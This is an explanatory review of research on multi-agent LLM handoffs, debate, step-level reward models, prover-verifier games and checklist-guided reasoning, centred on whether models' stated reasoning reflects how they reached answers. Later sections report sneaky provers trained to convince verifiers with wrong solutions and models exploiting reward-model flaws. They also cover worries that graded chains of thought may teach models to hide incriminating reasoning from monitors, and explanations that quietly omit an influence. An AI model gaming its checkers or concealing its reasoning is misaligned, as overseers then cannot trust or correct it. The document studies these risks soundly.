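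Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions. Claude had the highest repair rate as an executor, 10.01%, with a harm rate of 0.25%. As a critic, it had a repair rate of 3.04% and a harm rate of 1.90%. GPT-4o had the highest repair rate among the critics, 5.20%, with a harm rate of 0.89%. Gemini's rates were low in both roles, with repair rates of 1.27% as an executor and 2.66% as a critic, and a harm rate of 0.25% in each.

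These rates do not show that Claude is good at correcting others and Gemini is not. Barrak does not state their denominators, but they match whole numbers of cases from the 263 questions of one benchmark, AGIEval (10.01% is 79 of 789, the total for three arrangements of 263 questions). This suggests that they are shares of all questions, not of the errors that a stage could have repaired. If so, a stage that follows a weak planner has more opportunities to make corrections. Claude as executor followed GPT-4o in one of its three arrangements, and GPT-4o as planner was wrong on 40.5% of the AGIEval questions. Gemini as executor followed only Claude or another Gemini, which were wrong on 13.4% and 7.4%. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, but three Gemini stages scored at least as well on every benchmark, at a higher cost.

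The record is still useful for deciding which stage to inspect first, but it tracks correctness, not influence. A critic credited with a repair may have solved the question without using the earlier answers, and an executor blamed for harm might have made the same mistake alone. The rules also blame the planner whenever all three stages are wrong, even if each made a different mistake. To find out whether one stage's output caused the next stage's error, a researcher has to hide that output and run the next stage again, as Gong and colleagues did. The rules also require an answer key, which a system in use does not have, though Barrak suggests substitutes such as unit tests for code.

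### A round of debate

In a multi-agent debate, every agent both sends and receives messages. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) concentrates on debates between five copies of one model. Each copy first answers the question independently. In the next round, it receives the question, its own latest response and the other agents' full responses, and is told to use these opinions carefully as additional advice and revise its answer. All five revise at once, and they may repeat this for several rounds. The most common answer at the end becomes the group's answer.

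A debate could beat a single model because the agents learn from one another, or merely because there are five answers to vote on. To separate these explanations, Choi and colleagues also took a vote on the initial answers, before any discussion. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% as a single model, 76.9% with the initial vote, 73.8% with a vote after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 62.0% for a single model, 72.4% for the initial vote, 69.3% after two rounds and 67.6% after five. Debate did better on some benchmarks, such as a set of commonsense questions where Qwen scored 85.7% after two rounds and 83.0% with the initial vote.

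Earlier studies reported more consistent gains from debate, perhaps partly because of how they extracted each agent's final answer from its text. With an older extraction method, debate appeared to beat voting on grade-school maths by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older method had apparently marked many correct answers wrong.

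### Why counting answers does not raise the average belief

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a mathematical model of debate. It represents an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. An agent with 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5 in the right answer and gives that answer with the same probability. (Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from the distribution, then uses them to draw its answer.) For each answer it reads, the agent adds 1 to the corresponding number.

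Suppose five agents all start at 3 to 2, and each reads all five answers, including its own. On average three answers are right and two are wrong, so the numbers become 6 to 4 and the belief is still 0.6. In a single debate, the belief rises to 0.7 if four answers are right and falls to 0.5 if only two are, but the increases and decreases balance on average.

The same cancellation works for any starting belief. If an agent's numbers add up to *n*, its belief is *p*, and it reads *m* answers that are each right with probability *p*, its expected new belief is (*np* + *mp*)/(*n* + *m*) = *p*. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition. Three agents in a line may not, because the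 middle agent reads more answers than the agents at the ends, so their beliefs can diverge.

The theorem is about one agent's belief, so it does not directly apply to the vote. In the example, assuming only two possible answers, a vote before any discussion is right about 68% of the time, because the five agents err independently and the majority often outvotes those who are wrong. After one round, they all hold the same new belief, so they are more likely to be wrong together, and the vote is right about 67% of the time. In this model, discussion does not improve the individual agents on average, and it removes some of the independence that makes voting work.

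Real agents' accuracy fits the model only roughly. Choi and colleagues call the average accuracy per round essentially flat, and Qwen's accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, barely changed, from 79.0% in the first round to 78.7% in the fifth. But on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and Llama's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% in a single round.

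The model's most important assumption for interpreting a debate is that agents respond to counts of answers and not to arguments, so a careful proof and a lucky guess each add 1 to the count. The real agents received full responses and could have recognized a better argument. A flat average does not show that they ignored the arguments, because good and misleading ones could have cancelled out, much as help and harm did in the handoff experiment. Another assumption is that the agents are identical. When the researchers gave them different professional roles, several debates beat the vote on medical questions, though not on maths.

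Within this framework, debate can raise average accuracy only if something favours right answers over wrong ones. To show how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues locked every agent's answer as soon as it was right, which a real system could not do without the answer key. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. A practical substitute, locking an agent's answer when it matched the majority, reached 75.2%, below the 76.9% for a vote without debate.

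### Confidence, diversity and verification

Two 2026 papers accept the theorem but change its assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent report its confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. If the three right answers in the example each have a weight of 0.8 and the two wrong ones 0.4, the numbers become 5.4 to 2.8, and the belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.66. If the weights are swapped, the belief falls to about 0.54. The paper proves that the expected belief in the right answer increases as long as higher confidence goes with being right. Because language models are often confidently wrong, the researchers trained the agents to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use the confidence other agents reported.

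Their other change is to sample ten starting answers instead of five and keep a set of five with as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

More variety can lower accuracy in a system that counts answers. If seven of ten sampled answers are right and the other three are all different, the most varied five include all three wrong answers and only two right ones. Zhu and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that more distinct starting answers never lower the chance of success, which rules out this problem. In their experiments, variety without confidence did worse than a plain vote on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for both models (74.3% against 76.4%, and 68.7% against 71.1%).

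With both changes together, debate beat the plain vote in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. It is less clear that confidence was responsible, because training also rewarded the agents for right answers. Llama agents with varied starting answers did about as well on two benchmarks when their training included no confidence scores. On grade-school maths, they scored 89.1% without the scores and 89.0% with them.

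*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which the vote is wrong even though at least one agent gave the right answer. Debate raises the score when it recovers these minority answers or finds right answers that no agent had at first, and lowers it when it overturns answers that the vote had right. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the vote is right on 70, the right answer is present but outvoted on 15, and it is absent on 15. A debate that recovers 6 of the outvoted answers, finds 1 of the absent ones and overturns 5 of the 70 corrects 7 answers but raises the score by only 2 points.

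Counting alone cannot recover an answer held by a minority, so the model of Zhao and colleagues adds support for answers that survive verification. This raises the belief in the right answer only if that answer's share of the added support exceeds the current belief. For example, if support is 6 to 4 in favor of the right answer, the current belief is 0.6. Adding two units split 1.5 to 0.5 raises it to 0.625, while splitting them evenly lowers it to about 0.58. Weak verification can therefore make a group worse, and the better the group already is, the more accurate its verification has to be.

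Some evidence suggests that agents respond to more than answer counts. Zhao and colleagues report that correct evidence changed the agents' answers even when the set of proposed answers stayed the same. Ordinary debate between Qwen3-4B agents also beat a vote among 20 answers, by 74.8% to 71.6% on average over eight sets of questions, whereas the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate. But 2.5 of those 3.2 points come from one set of 60 questions about moral scenarios, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The researchers also infer the added support, a theoretical quantity, from changes in the answers. It does not show which sentences in a message changed an agent's answer, or whether the sentences caused the change at all.

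### Whether the stated reasons changed the answer

When a transcript shows an agent changing its answer after reading another agent's argument, the agent may have been persuaded by the argument, copied its conclusion, or sided with the larger group. The transcript would look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires an intervention test that changes a message's conclusion but not its reasons.

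Gong and colleagues ran such a test by taking correct messages, on questions the receiver could solve alone, and replacing only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. The rest of the reasoning still supported the right answer. GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer on 12 of 48 LBMusique questions and 9 of 81 HotpotQA questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 13 of 51 and 10 of 80. Kimi K2.6 switched much less often, on 3 of 49 and 2 of 83, and the three receivers together switched on only 1 of 113 BIRD questions. Some models therefore do copy a bare conclusion on some tasks, and in those cases the stated reasons cannot have produced the wrong answer, since they supported the right one.

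In other cases, the reasons in a message do matter. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the messages for LBMusique, its wrong messages lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone but raised it by 19.1 points on the others. In 86% of the cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared in the message's reasoning, so the receiver had apparently used the intermediate steps and rejected the conclusion.

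Gong and colleagues had receivers write a chain of thought, both as a possible defence against wrong messages and as evidence of how the receivers responded to them. It was an unreliable defence. On HotpotQA, the rate at which wrong messages replaced right answers changed by no more than about two percentage points for three models. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 15% to 32%, though the increase was not statistically significant. The chain of thought worked far better against conflicts that the researchers had planted, where DeepSeek's rate fell from 45% to 9%. Tests with planted mistakes may therefore exaggerate how much a chain of thought protects a pipeline from the mistakes that agents make naturally.

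The explanations varied in how much they disclosed about the influence of a teammate's message. In the question about the two directors, DeepSeek noted that the teammate's choice of Wang was odd but followed it "for consistency", so a reader could see the teammate's influence. Another question asked when the football club Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The passages mention a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010, and without a message DeepSeek chose 2010. After reading a message that said 2005, it quoted the passage about the league win, called it the most recent victory and left out the cup win. The quotation is genuine, so a reviewer who checked only that would find nothing wrong. As in a failed hidden-cue test, the message's influence shows only in what the explanation omits.

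Two annotators read 60 explanations from cases where DeepSeek or Kimi had switched from a right answer to a wrong one given in a message. They agreed on 59 of the 60 about whether the model had engaged with the evidence, and in nearly all of them it had. They also tried to separate explanations in which the model acknowledged a conflict but followed the message anyway from those in which it rationalized the message's answer. They could not do this reliably enough for the researchers to report the results.

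## Checker models and labelled steps

A checker only has to judge what another model wrote, whereas the agents in a handoff or a debate read one another's messages to answer the question themselves. Developers use a checker's verdicts to pick the best of several solutions, to send a draft back for repair, or to reward a model during training. Each use can make the visible steps more accurate or easier to follow. It is much less clear that any of them makes the steps a truer account of how the model reached its answer, since a checker receives only the text.

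### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

A reward model is a checker that outputs a number, usually the probability that something is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two main kinds. An outcome reward model receives a question and a whole solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is right, given the question and the steps before it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compares the two.

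One problem from their labelling interface shows the difference. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Here are two invented solutions, each with a mistake:

| Step | Solution A | Label | Solution B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The numerator is *x*, the denominator 3*x* − 7 | Right | The numerator is *x*, the denominator 3*x* − 7 | Right |
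| 2 | *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 | Right | *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 | Right |
| 3 | 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 | Right | 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 | Wrong |
| 4 | *x* = 7 | Wrong | *x* = 14 | None |
| Answer only | 7 | Wrong | 14 | Right |

Solution B fails to double the 7, and its last line does not follow from the line before, but its answer happens to be right. An outcome reward model therefore learns to give B a high score. It also learns to give A a low score, but not which step is wrong, although three of A's four steps are sound. The step labels mark the first mistake in each solution and stop there, so the last step of B has no label.

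Lightman and colleagues rank whole solutions by multiplying their step probabilities. If a process reward model gives the steps of solution A probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the solution scores about 0.09. Multiplying slightly penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.67. Using the lowest step probability instead made little difference.

People had to label the steps, whereas an answer key can supply outcome labels automatically. The labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, where a neutral step was sound but did not advance the solution. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of those solutions had wrong answers, but the process reward model in use at the time rated them highly, so each was certain to contain a mistake that the model had missed. The researchers estimate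 that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

### How the two reward models compared

For each test problem, a model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions and each reward model picked one. With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the process reward model picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in the training data, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

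The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison with smaller models and identical training solutions. The large process reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. Step labels again worked best, whatever the amount of data. A single label per solution from the large model worked better than an answer key, probably because solutions like B get credit under an answer key. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found that the two kinds of supervision gave similar results on grade-school maths. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the small number of step labels in that study.

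A process reward model can still accept a wrong step that reads well. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The reward model accepted a step in the solution that put the count at five ways of returning the same colour out of 30, which gave an answer of 1/6. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from.

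The model that wrote the solutions never received a reward from either checker, so although the experiment shows that step labels produce a better checker, it does not show that they change how a model reasons. The researchers also did not test whether any final answer depended on the steps that the checker approved.

### A prover, its sneaky twin and a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a checker model to change how another model writes its solutions. They first trained a GPT-4-family model with rewards only for right answers, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn high rewards. The model became very accurate at grade-school maths, but it began to solve each question in several ways within one long text, and its later solutions were largely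 unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

Their remedy is a game between two models. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and its prompt assigns it one of two roles. A helpful prover should write a right solution that convinces the verifier. A sneaky prover should write a wrong solution that convinces the verifier. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be right. In the main experiment its original training had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation. Each round of the game has two phases:

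1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem.
2. They fix the verifier and train the prover against it, choosing the role at random. Both roles share one set of parameters.

Both models then return to their starting parameters, and only the verifier's training data changes, because it now includes the latest sneaky solutions.

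The reward compares the solutions that the prover wrote for one problem in one role. The researchers subtract the average verifier score from each solution's score. If the result is positive, the prover receives it as a reward when the solution suits its role, and as a penalty when it doesn't. Every solution below the average receives −1. With four solutions to a problem, the rewards might be as follows:

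| Verifier score relative to average | Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | Right | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| +0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1.0 | Right | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −1.5 | Wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately penalised a helpful prover more for a right solution that fails to convince (third row) than for a wrong one that is mildly convincing (second row). They also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but the game worked less well. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without looking for mistakes.

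In theory, the game should ideally meet two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. This is unrelated to whether a chain of thought fully describes the model's reasoning. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if provers can be any function from problems to solutions, both conditions hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as possible. Real language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so only experiments could show how close they come to the ideal.

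### What the game did to the solutions

Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers also trained separate attackers. After the first round, none of these defeated a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

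The mistakes also became harder to spot. One early sneaky solution was for a problem asking how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remained after Alex sold 60% of them. It contained speculation about his relatives instead of the calculation, but the verifier scored it highly. A later solution calculated how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet of wall if each gallon covered 400. Its steps were sensible except for the division, which gave 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons when three would be enough.

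To test whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, the researchers gave 75 contractors helpful solutions from each round, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments. Contractors judged solutions from later rounds more accurately and quickly, until the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the initial model's.

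The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. They became harder for people to judge in later rounds, as they did for the verifier, but the human result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice or fatigue could have affected the trend, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, though still far more than the initial model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Lightman and colleagues had reported a negative tax, because their step labels improved results. The findings are compatible, since Lightman and colleagues used the labels to choose among finished solutions, whereas Kirchner and colleagues changed how the prover wrote its solutions.

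Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the legibility tax might shrink or disappear if one model solved the problem however worked best and a second turned its reasoning into a readable proof. This would suit a reader who wants to know whether 14 is the right numerator, but the proof would be a different text from the reasoning that produced the answer. They accept this, because they define legibility as letting someone verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". A solution can therefore be legible in their sense without being faithful to the model's reasoning.

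The method also depends on the verifier's size. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool and the solutions were difficult to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The experiments used only grade-school maths, with an answer key available throughout.

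### Replacing the human labels

Later work has looked for cheaper sources of step labels. One method, Math-Shepherd, estimates them by sampling. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes how a model continues the solution several times from a given step (eight times in that paper's experiments), and the label depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations from step 3 of solution A reach 14, the step gets an estimated value of 0.75. This value measures how promising the step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. The estimate would be high for a false step from which the model usually recovers and low for a true step that leads into difficult algebra.

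*ScalePRM* (2025) trains process reward models without an answer key by spending more computation on verification. One version writes a rationale before each verdict. This gives a reviewer more to inspect, but the rationale is itself a chain of thought and may not be the reason for the verdict.

A method called TIPS drops the step labels altogether. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a checker examines a solution in its own chain of thought, then predicts whether the answer is right, and is rewarded only for that prediction. The idea is that a checker which examines the steps accurately will predict the outcome correctly more often, so training should also improve step checking. According to the paper, the checker's chain of thought must contain information about the steps if their validity determines the outcome and the checker needs the chain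 of thought to predict it. Solution B does not meet the first condition, because its answer is right despite the error in its third step. If the checker already had the correct answer, 14, it could predict the outcome without a chain of thought, so the second condition would fail.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to learned checkers in general because they can be gamed and their judgments are hard to inspect. It replaces them with rules that a program can enforce, derived from each operation's declared input and output types. These rules need no step labels, and their results don't depend on how well a step is written. However, they require steps in a form that a program can check, and ordinary written reasoning is seldom in that form.

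### Auditing an agent's beliefs before it acts

A checker can also work while a model is answering. This matters more for agents than for single answers, because an agent may store an unsupported claim in its memory and act on it later. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed SAVeR for this situation in *Verify Before You Commit*. It checks a belief, meaning a claim together with the reasoning steps that led to it, before the agent acts on it.

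The model first answers under four different personas, such as one that states its assumptions first and one that starts from the evidence. A selection procedure keeps two of the four answers, favouring pairs whose reasoning differs in structure, so that the two are less likely to share a flaw. An auditor then checks the steps for six kinds of violation: missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralizations. It flags each violation and states what would resolve it. The model rewrites only the flagged parts, and the auditor checks again, for up to ten rounds.

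In one example, the question was how many seats an arena had. One persona estimated 3,500 to 4,000 from similar arenas and settled on 3,700. The auditor flagged this as an unjustified inference and required a sentence from the sources stating the capacity. The agent then replaced its guess with the documented number.

Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful when the question, the earlier steps and the available evidence support it. Formally, a support score runs from 0 to 1, and a step below 0.5 counts as unfaithful. This is the "supported by the evidence" sense of the word. They did measure it, along with accuracy, and these are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA:

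| Method | Exactly matching answers (%) | Unsupported steps (%) | Reasoning with no violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 38.3 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| Multi-agent debate | 43.1 | 23.9 | 36.7 |
| SAVeR without repair | 44.0 | 37.6 | 33.7 |
| SAVeR | 43.7 | 9.1 | 81.4 |

The counts of remaining violations in the last column come from the same auditing protocol that identifies violations for the model to repair. A low count therefore shows partly that the model has met this auditor's criteria. The auditor also uses the same underlying model, so both may miss the same violations.

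In the bottom two rows, repair cut the share of unsupported steps from 37.6% to 9.1%, yet accuracy stayed almost the same. Most of the flagged steps may have been true and only lacked a source, or the answers may never have depended much on them. An intervention test could distinguish these explanations by putting a flawed step back and checking whether the answer changed, but Yuan and colleagues did not report one.

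### A skeptic, a researcher and a judge

*MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking among several roles, all of which one language model can play. After a planning stage produces a draft, a skeptic lists questions about its facts and logic. A responder defends the draft, and a researcher independently checks the disputed claims. A judge then accepts the draft, sends it back for revision or orders a new plan, with at most three rounds in the main experiments. The researcher relies on what the model learned in training and does not consult outside sources, so an error learned in training can pass from the draft to the check.

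In the paper's case study, the loop was used to answer whether goldfish are harder to care for than isopods (a group of crustaceans that includes woodlice), and the first draft correctly answered yes. The skeptic asked for the biochemistry of the nitrogen cycle in an aquarium, the researcher supplied it, and the judge rejected the draft because its causal analysis was incomplete. The revised draft again answered yes, but also explained how specialized bacteria oxidize toxic ammonia. A reader would find this draft more convincing, but the model had already given its answer before the bacteria came up, so they cannot be why it first answered yes.

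Yao and colleagues measured accuracy and had GPT-4o rate the explanations from 1 to 100 for plausibility and causal depth, factual accuracy, completeness, and structure. Five PhD students also compared anonymous answers from five systems and most often preferred MAVEN's. On StrategyQA, MAVEN raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 81.3% to 82.0%, and the rating for plausibility and causal depth from 84.5 to 91.5. Accuracy improved more on TruthfulQA, from 85.7% to 90.0%. The ratings measure how good the explanations look to a judge, so they are evidence only of plausibility. Yao and colleagues do not define or test faithfulness.

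It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the checking. MAVEN skips the loop for questions it classifies as simple, which made up 96.3% of those in HaluEval, a benchmark about invented facts. The plausibility rating there still rose from 85.9 to 90.7. Perfect ratings on the remaining 3.7% of questions would have added only about half a point if those questions had started near the average. On StrategyQA, where most questions went through the loop, removing the repeated rounds lowered accuracy to 76.7%, below that of DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. The loop helped there, though it may have done so partly by correcting errors that the earlier stages introduced.

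### When convincing steps earn the reward

Training a model against a checker's reward changes its parameters, so it becomes more likely to write whatever the checker accepts. Selection and repair mostly avoid this problem, because selection leaves the model unchanged and repair alters only one text. A model in training can get a higher reward by working through sounder steps, or by reaching its answer as before and writing steps that look sounder. In the question about Huhulian televisions, a model that had already reached 7.2% before writing anything would get the same reward for a tidy multiplication as a model that needed the multiplication. A reward for a well-placed image crop has the same weakness.

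Kirchner and colleagues show that a prover can learn to convince a verifier with answers that are mostly wrong. In one variant of their game, the prover had no assigned role and its reward was the verifier's score. They ran each round until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers to the training problems were correct. New verifiers trained on the resulting solutions were generally harder to fool, but there was no clear sign that the solutions became easier for people to judge. Scoring each step does not remove the danger that a model will learn to fool its scorer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scores of process reward models can exploit systematic flaws in those scores without reasoning any better.

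In 2023, Lightman and colleagues were more hopeful. They argued that rewarding each step would encourage a process that people endorse and make reasoning easier to interpret. The disagreement depends largely on whether the model needs the text. A reward for sound steps has to act at least partly on the reasoning itself if the problem is too hard to solve without writing, but may only change the presentation if the model can manage without it. Kirchner and colleagues also worry that pressure on the chain of thought could make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

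OpenAI's stated policy is now to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because it wants to read them for signs of misbehaviour. Its automated graders, language models that score transcripts, are not supposed to receive the chains. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading them can work far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs, but researchers worry that changes in training could make this less effective. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

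The policy has proved hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that graders received chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. After investigating, OpenAI was less concerned about these particular incidents, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI has kept the policy because it expects that enough grading of chains of thought would eventually make them less useful for monitoring.

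The policy still lets developers reward the solution shown to the user, much as the prover-verifier game does. A reviewer would probably do best to read that solution to check the mathematics, but has more reason to read the ungraded chain of thought to learn how the model got there, even though the model wasn't trained to make it easy to follow.

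## Experts who correct a checklist before the model decides

Developers use schema-guided reasoning to make mistakes in a model's steps easier to correct. The model fills in a fixed structure, such as a marking rubric or a checklist, before it gives its decision. A teacher or doctor who finds a mistake can then change one entry, instead of rewriting a paragraph, and get a new decision. Somov and colleagues tested whether the decision changes along with the entry. Often it did not, even when the model's first decision had matched its checklist. Edits change the decision much more reliably if a program computes it from the checklist, but that still doesn't show how the model arrived at the entries.

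### A structure that determines the answer

*LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes schema-guided reasoning as turning knowledge about a field into a required output format. A medical schema might take the model through vital signs, laboratory results and symptoms in a fixed order, with points to check under each. Developers can enforce the format by blocking any output that would break it, or ask for it in the prompt, as Somov and colleagues did.

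Suppose a rubric has four items worth 2, 3, 3 and 2 points. The model marks the third item false and the others true, then gives a grade of 7. A teacher sees that the student did make the third point and changes that entry to true, so the grade should be 10. If the model still gives 7, it has ignored the correction. If it gives 9, it has probably used the correction but added the points incorrectly.

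In each of Somov and colleagues' tasks, a fixed rule, *C*, turns the structure into a decision. For the rubric, *C* adds up the points for the items marked true.

| Benchmark | Input | Structure that the model writes | Edit | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | 6–8 rubric entries, true or false | Flip entries | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | A claim, with questions and explanations | 1–7 yes/no answers | Flip answers | 178 |
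| TabFact | A statement and a table | A query that checks the statement | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | A short Python function and its input | A trace of the variables, 3–15 steps | Change a value | 788 |

### From an edit to two scores

The test has three stages:

1. The model reads the input and writes a structure, *m*, and a decision, *y*.
2. The researchers compare *m* with the benchmark's reference structure. If *m* is wrong, they replace it with the reference. If *m* is right, they introduce an error that changes the decision it implies. Either way, the result is an edited structure, *m*′.
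3. The model receives the same input again, with *m*′ already in place as the start of its own reply. The reply breaks off at a label such as "Final grade", and the model adds only a new decision, *y*′.

The corrections came from the benchmarks' annotations, and no experts took part. The standard prompt does not mention that anyone has edited the structure, so the context looks as if the model had written *m*′ itself. Other systems signal the change. *Deep Interaction (2026)*, for instance, highlights the passages a person has edited and removes most of the text after them.

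One RiceChem question asks why each further electron is harder to remove from silicon. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight checklist items true for one student's answer and gave it a 7, since each item is worth one point in this prompt. When Somov and colleagues changed one true item to false, the model lowered the grade to 6, as it should. It gave another student a 6, but the reference checklist had only two true items, and when given that checklist the model changed the grade to 2. The researchers describe the original checklist as supporting a 6, but only four of its items are marked true, so the first grade did not match the checklist even before the correction.

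The two scores are shares of all the questions:

- *F*₁, consistency before the edit, is the share for which *C*(*m*) = *y*.
- *F*₂, consistency before and after the edit, is the share for which both *C*(*m*) = *y* and *C*(*m*′) = *y*′.

Somov and colleagues call both scores measures of faithfulness, but the first measures only agreement, which a model can also reach by a shortcut. The second score is better evidence that the decision depends on the structure. The difference between them is the share of questions on which the model was consistent at first but not after the edit.

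### What the 12 models did

The models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. These are averages over all 12:

| Benchmark | Consistent before | Consistent before and after | Gap | Share of consistent cases that survived the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 72% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 65% |
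| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 75% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 49% |

Somov and colleagues report slightly different averages, with gaps of about 18 to 23 points on three benchmarks and a drop from about 0.72 to 0.49 on fact-checking. These averages match their detailed results only if the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is left out.

The gap on TabFact is small because models seldom gave the result that their own query implied even before an edit, so an edit could not lower consistency much. The small gap is therefore not a sign of success. The last column corrects for the low starting consistency, and on that measure TabFact looks much like chemistry grading.

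Individual models differed far more than the averages suggest. On chemistry grading, Llama-3.1 70B's score fell from 0.70 to 0.64, so about nine in ten of its consistent grades stayed consistent after the edit. On code traces, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 0.74 to 0.16, so about two in ten of its consistent answers did.

Somov and colleagues attribute this contrast to whether the model can reach the answer without the structure. A rubric grade is hard to guess from a student's essay, and average accuracy on RiceChem was about the same with the rubric step (28%) as without it (27%). A good code model can work out the output of a short function without the trace. Models can also fact-check directly, and the 11 tested both ways reached 82% accuracy without the checklist and 61% when they had to fill it in first.

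Part of the fact-checking gap may have a simpler cause: the instructions call for a verdict based on the checklist but don't include the rule for turning several yes/no answers into "Supported" or "Refuted". The model must infer that rule from the examples in the prompt, and if it infers the wrong one, it appears to ignore the checklist.

### Why corrections worked less well than introduced errors

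For most models, introducing an error into the checklist changed the decision more reliably than correcting an error repaired it. The difference was largest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on fact-checking. This is a problem for expert reviewers, who rely on their corrections to repair the model's decisions.

The cause is less clear, because the researchers made the two kinds of edit on different questions. They corrected structures that the model had got wrong, probably on harder questions, and introduced errors into structures that it had got right, probably on easier ones. After a correction, whatever led the model to misread a student's answer is still in the context when it regrades the answer, and may lead it to the same conclusion. On the easier questions, the model was probably also better at turning a structure into a decision.

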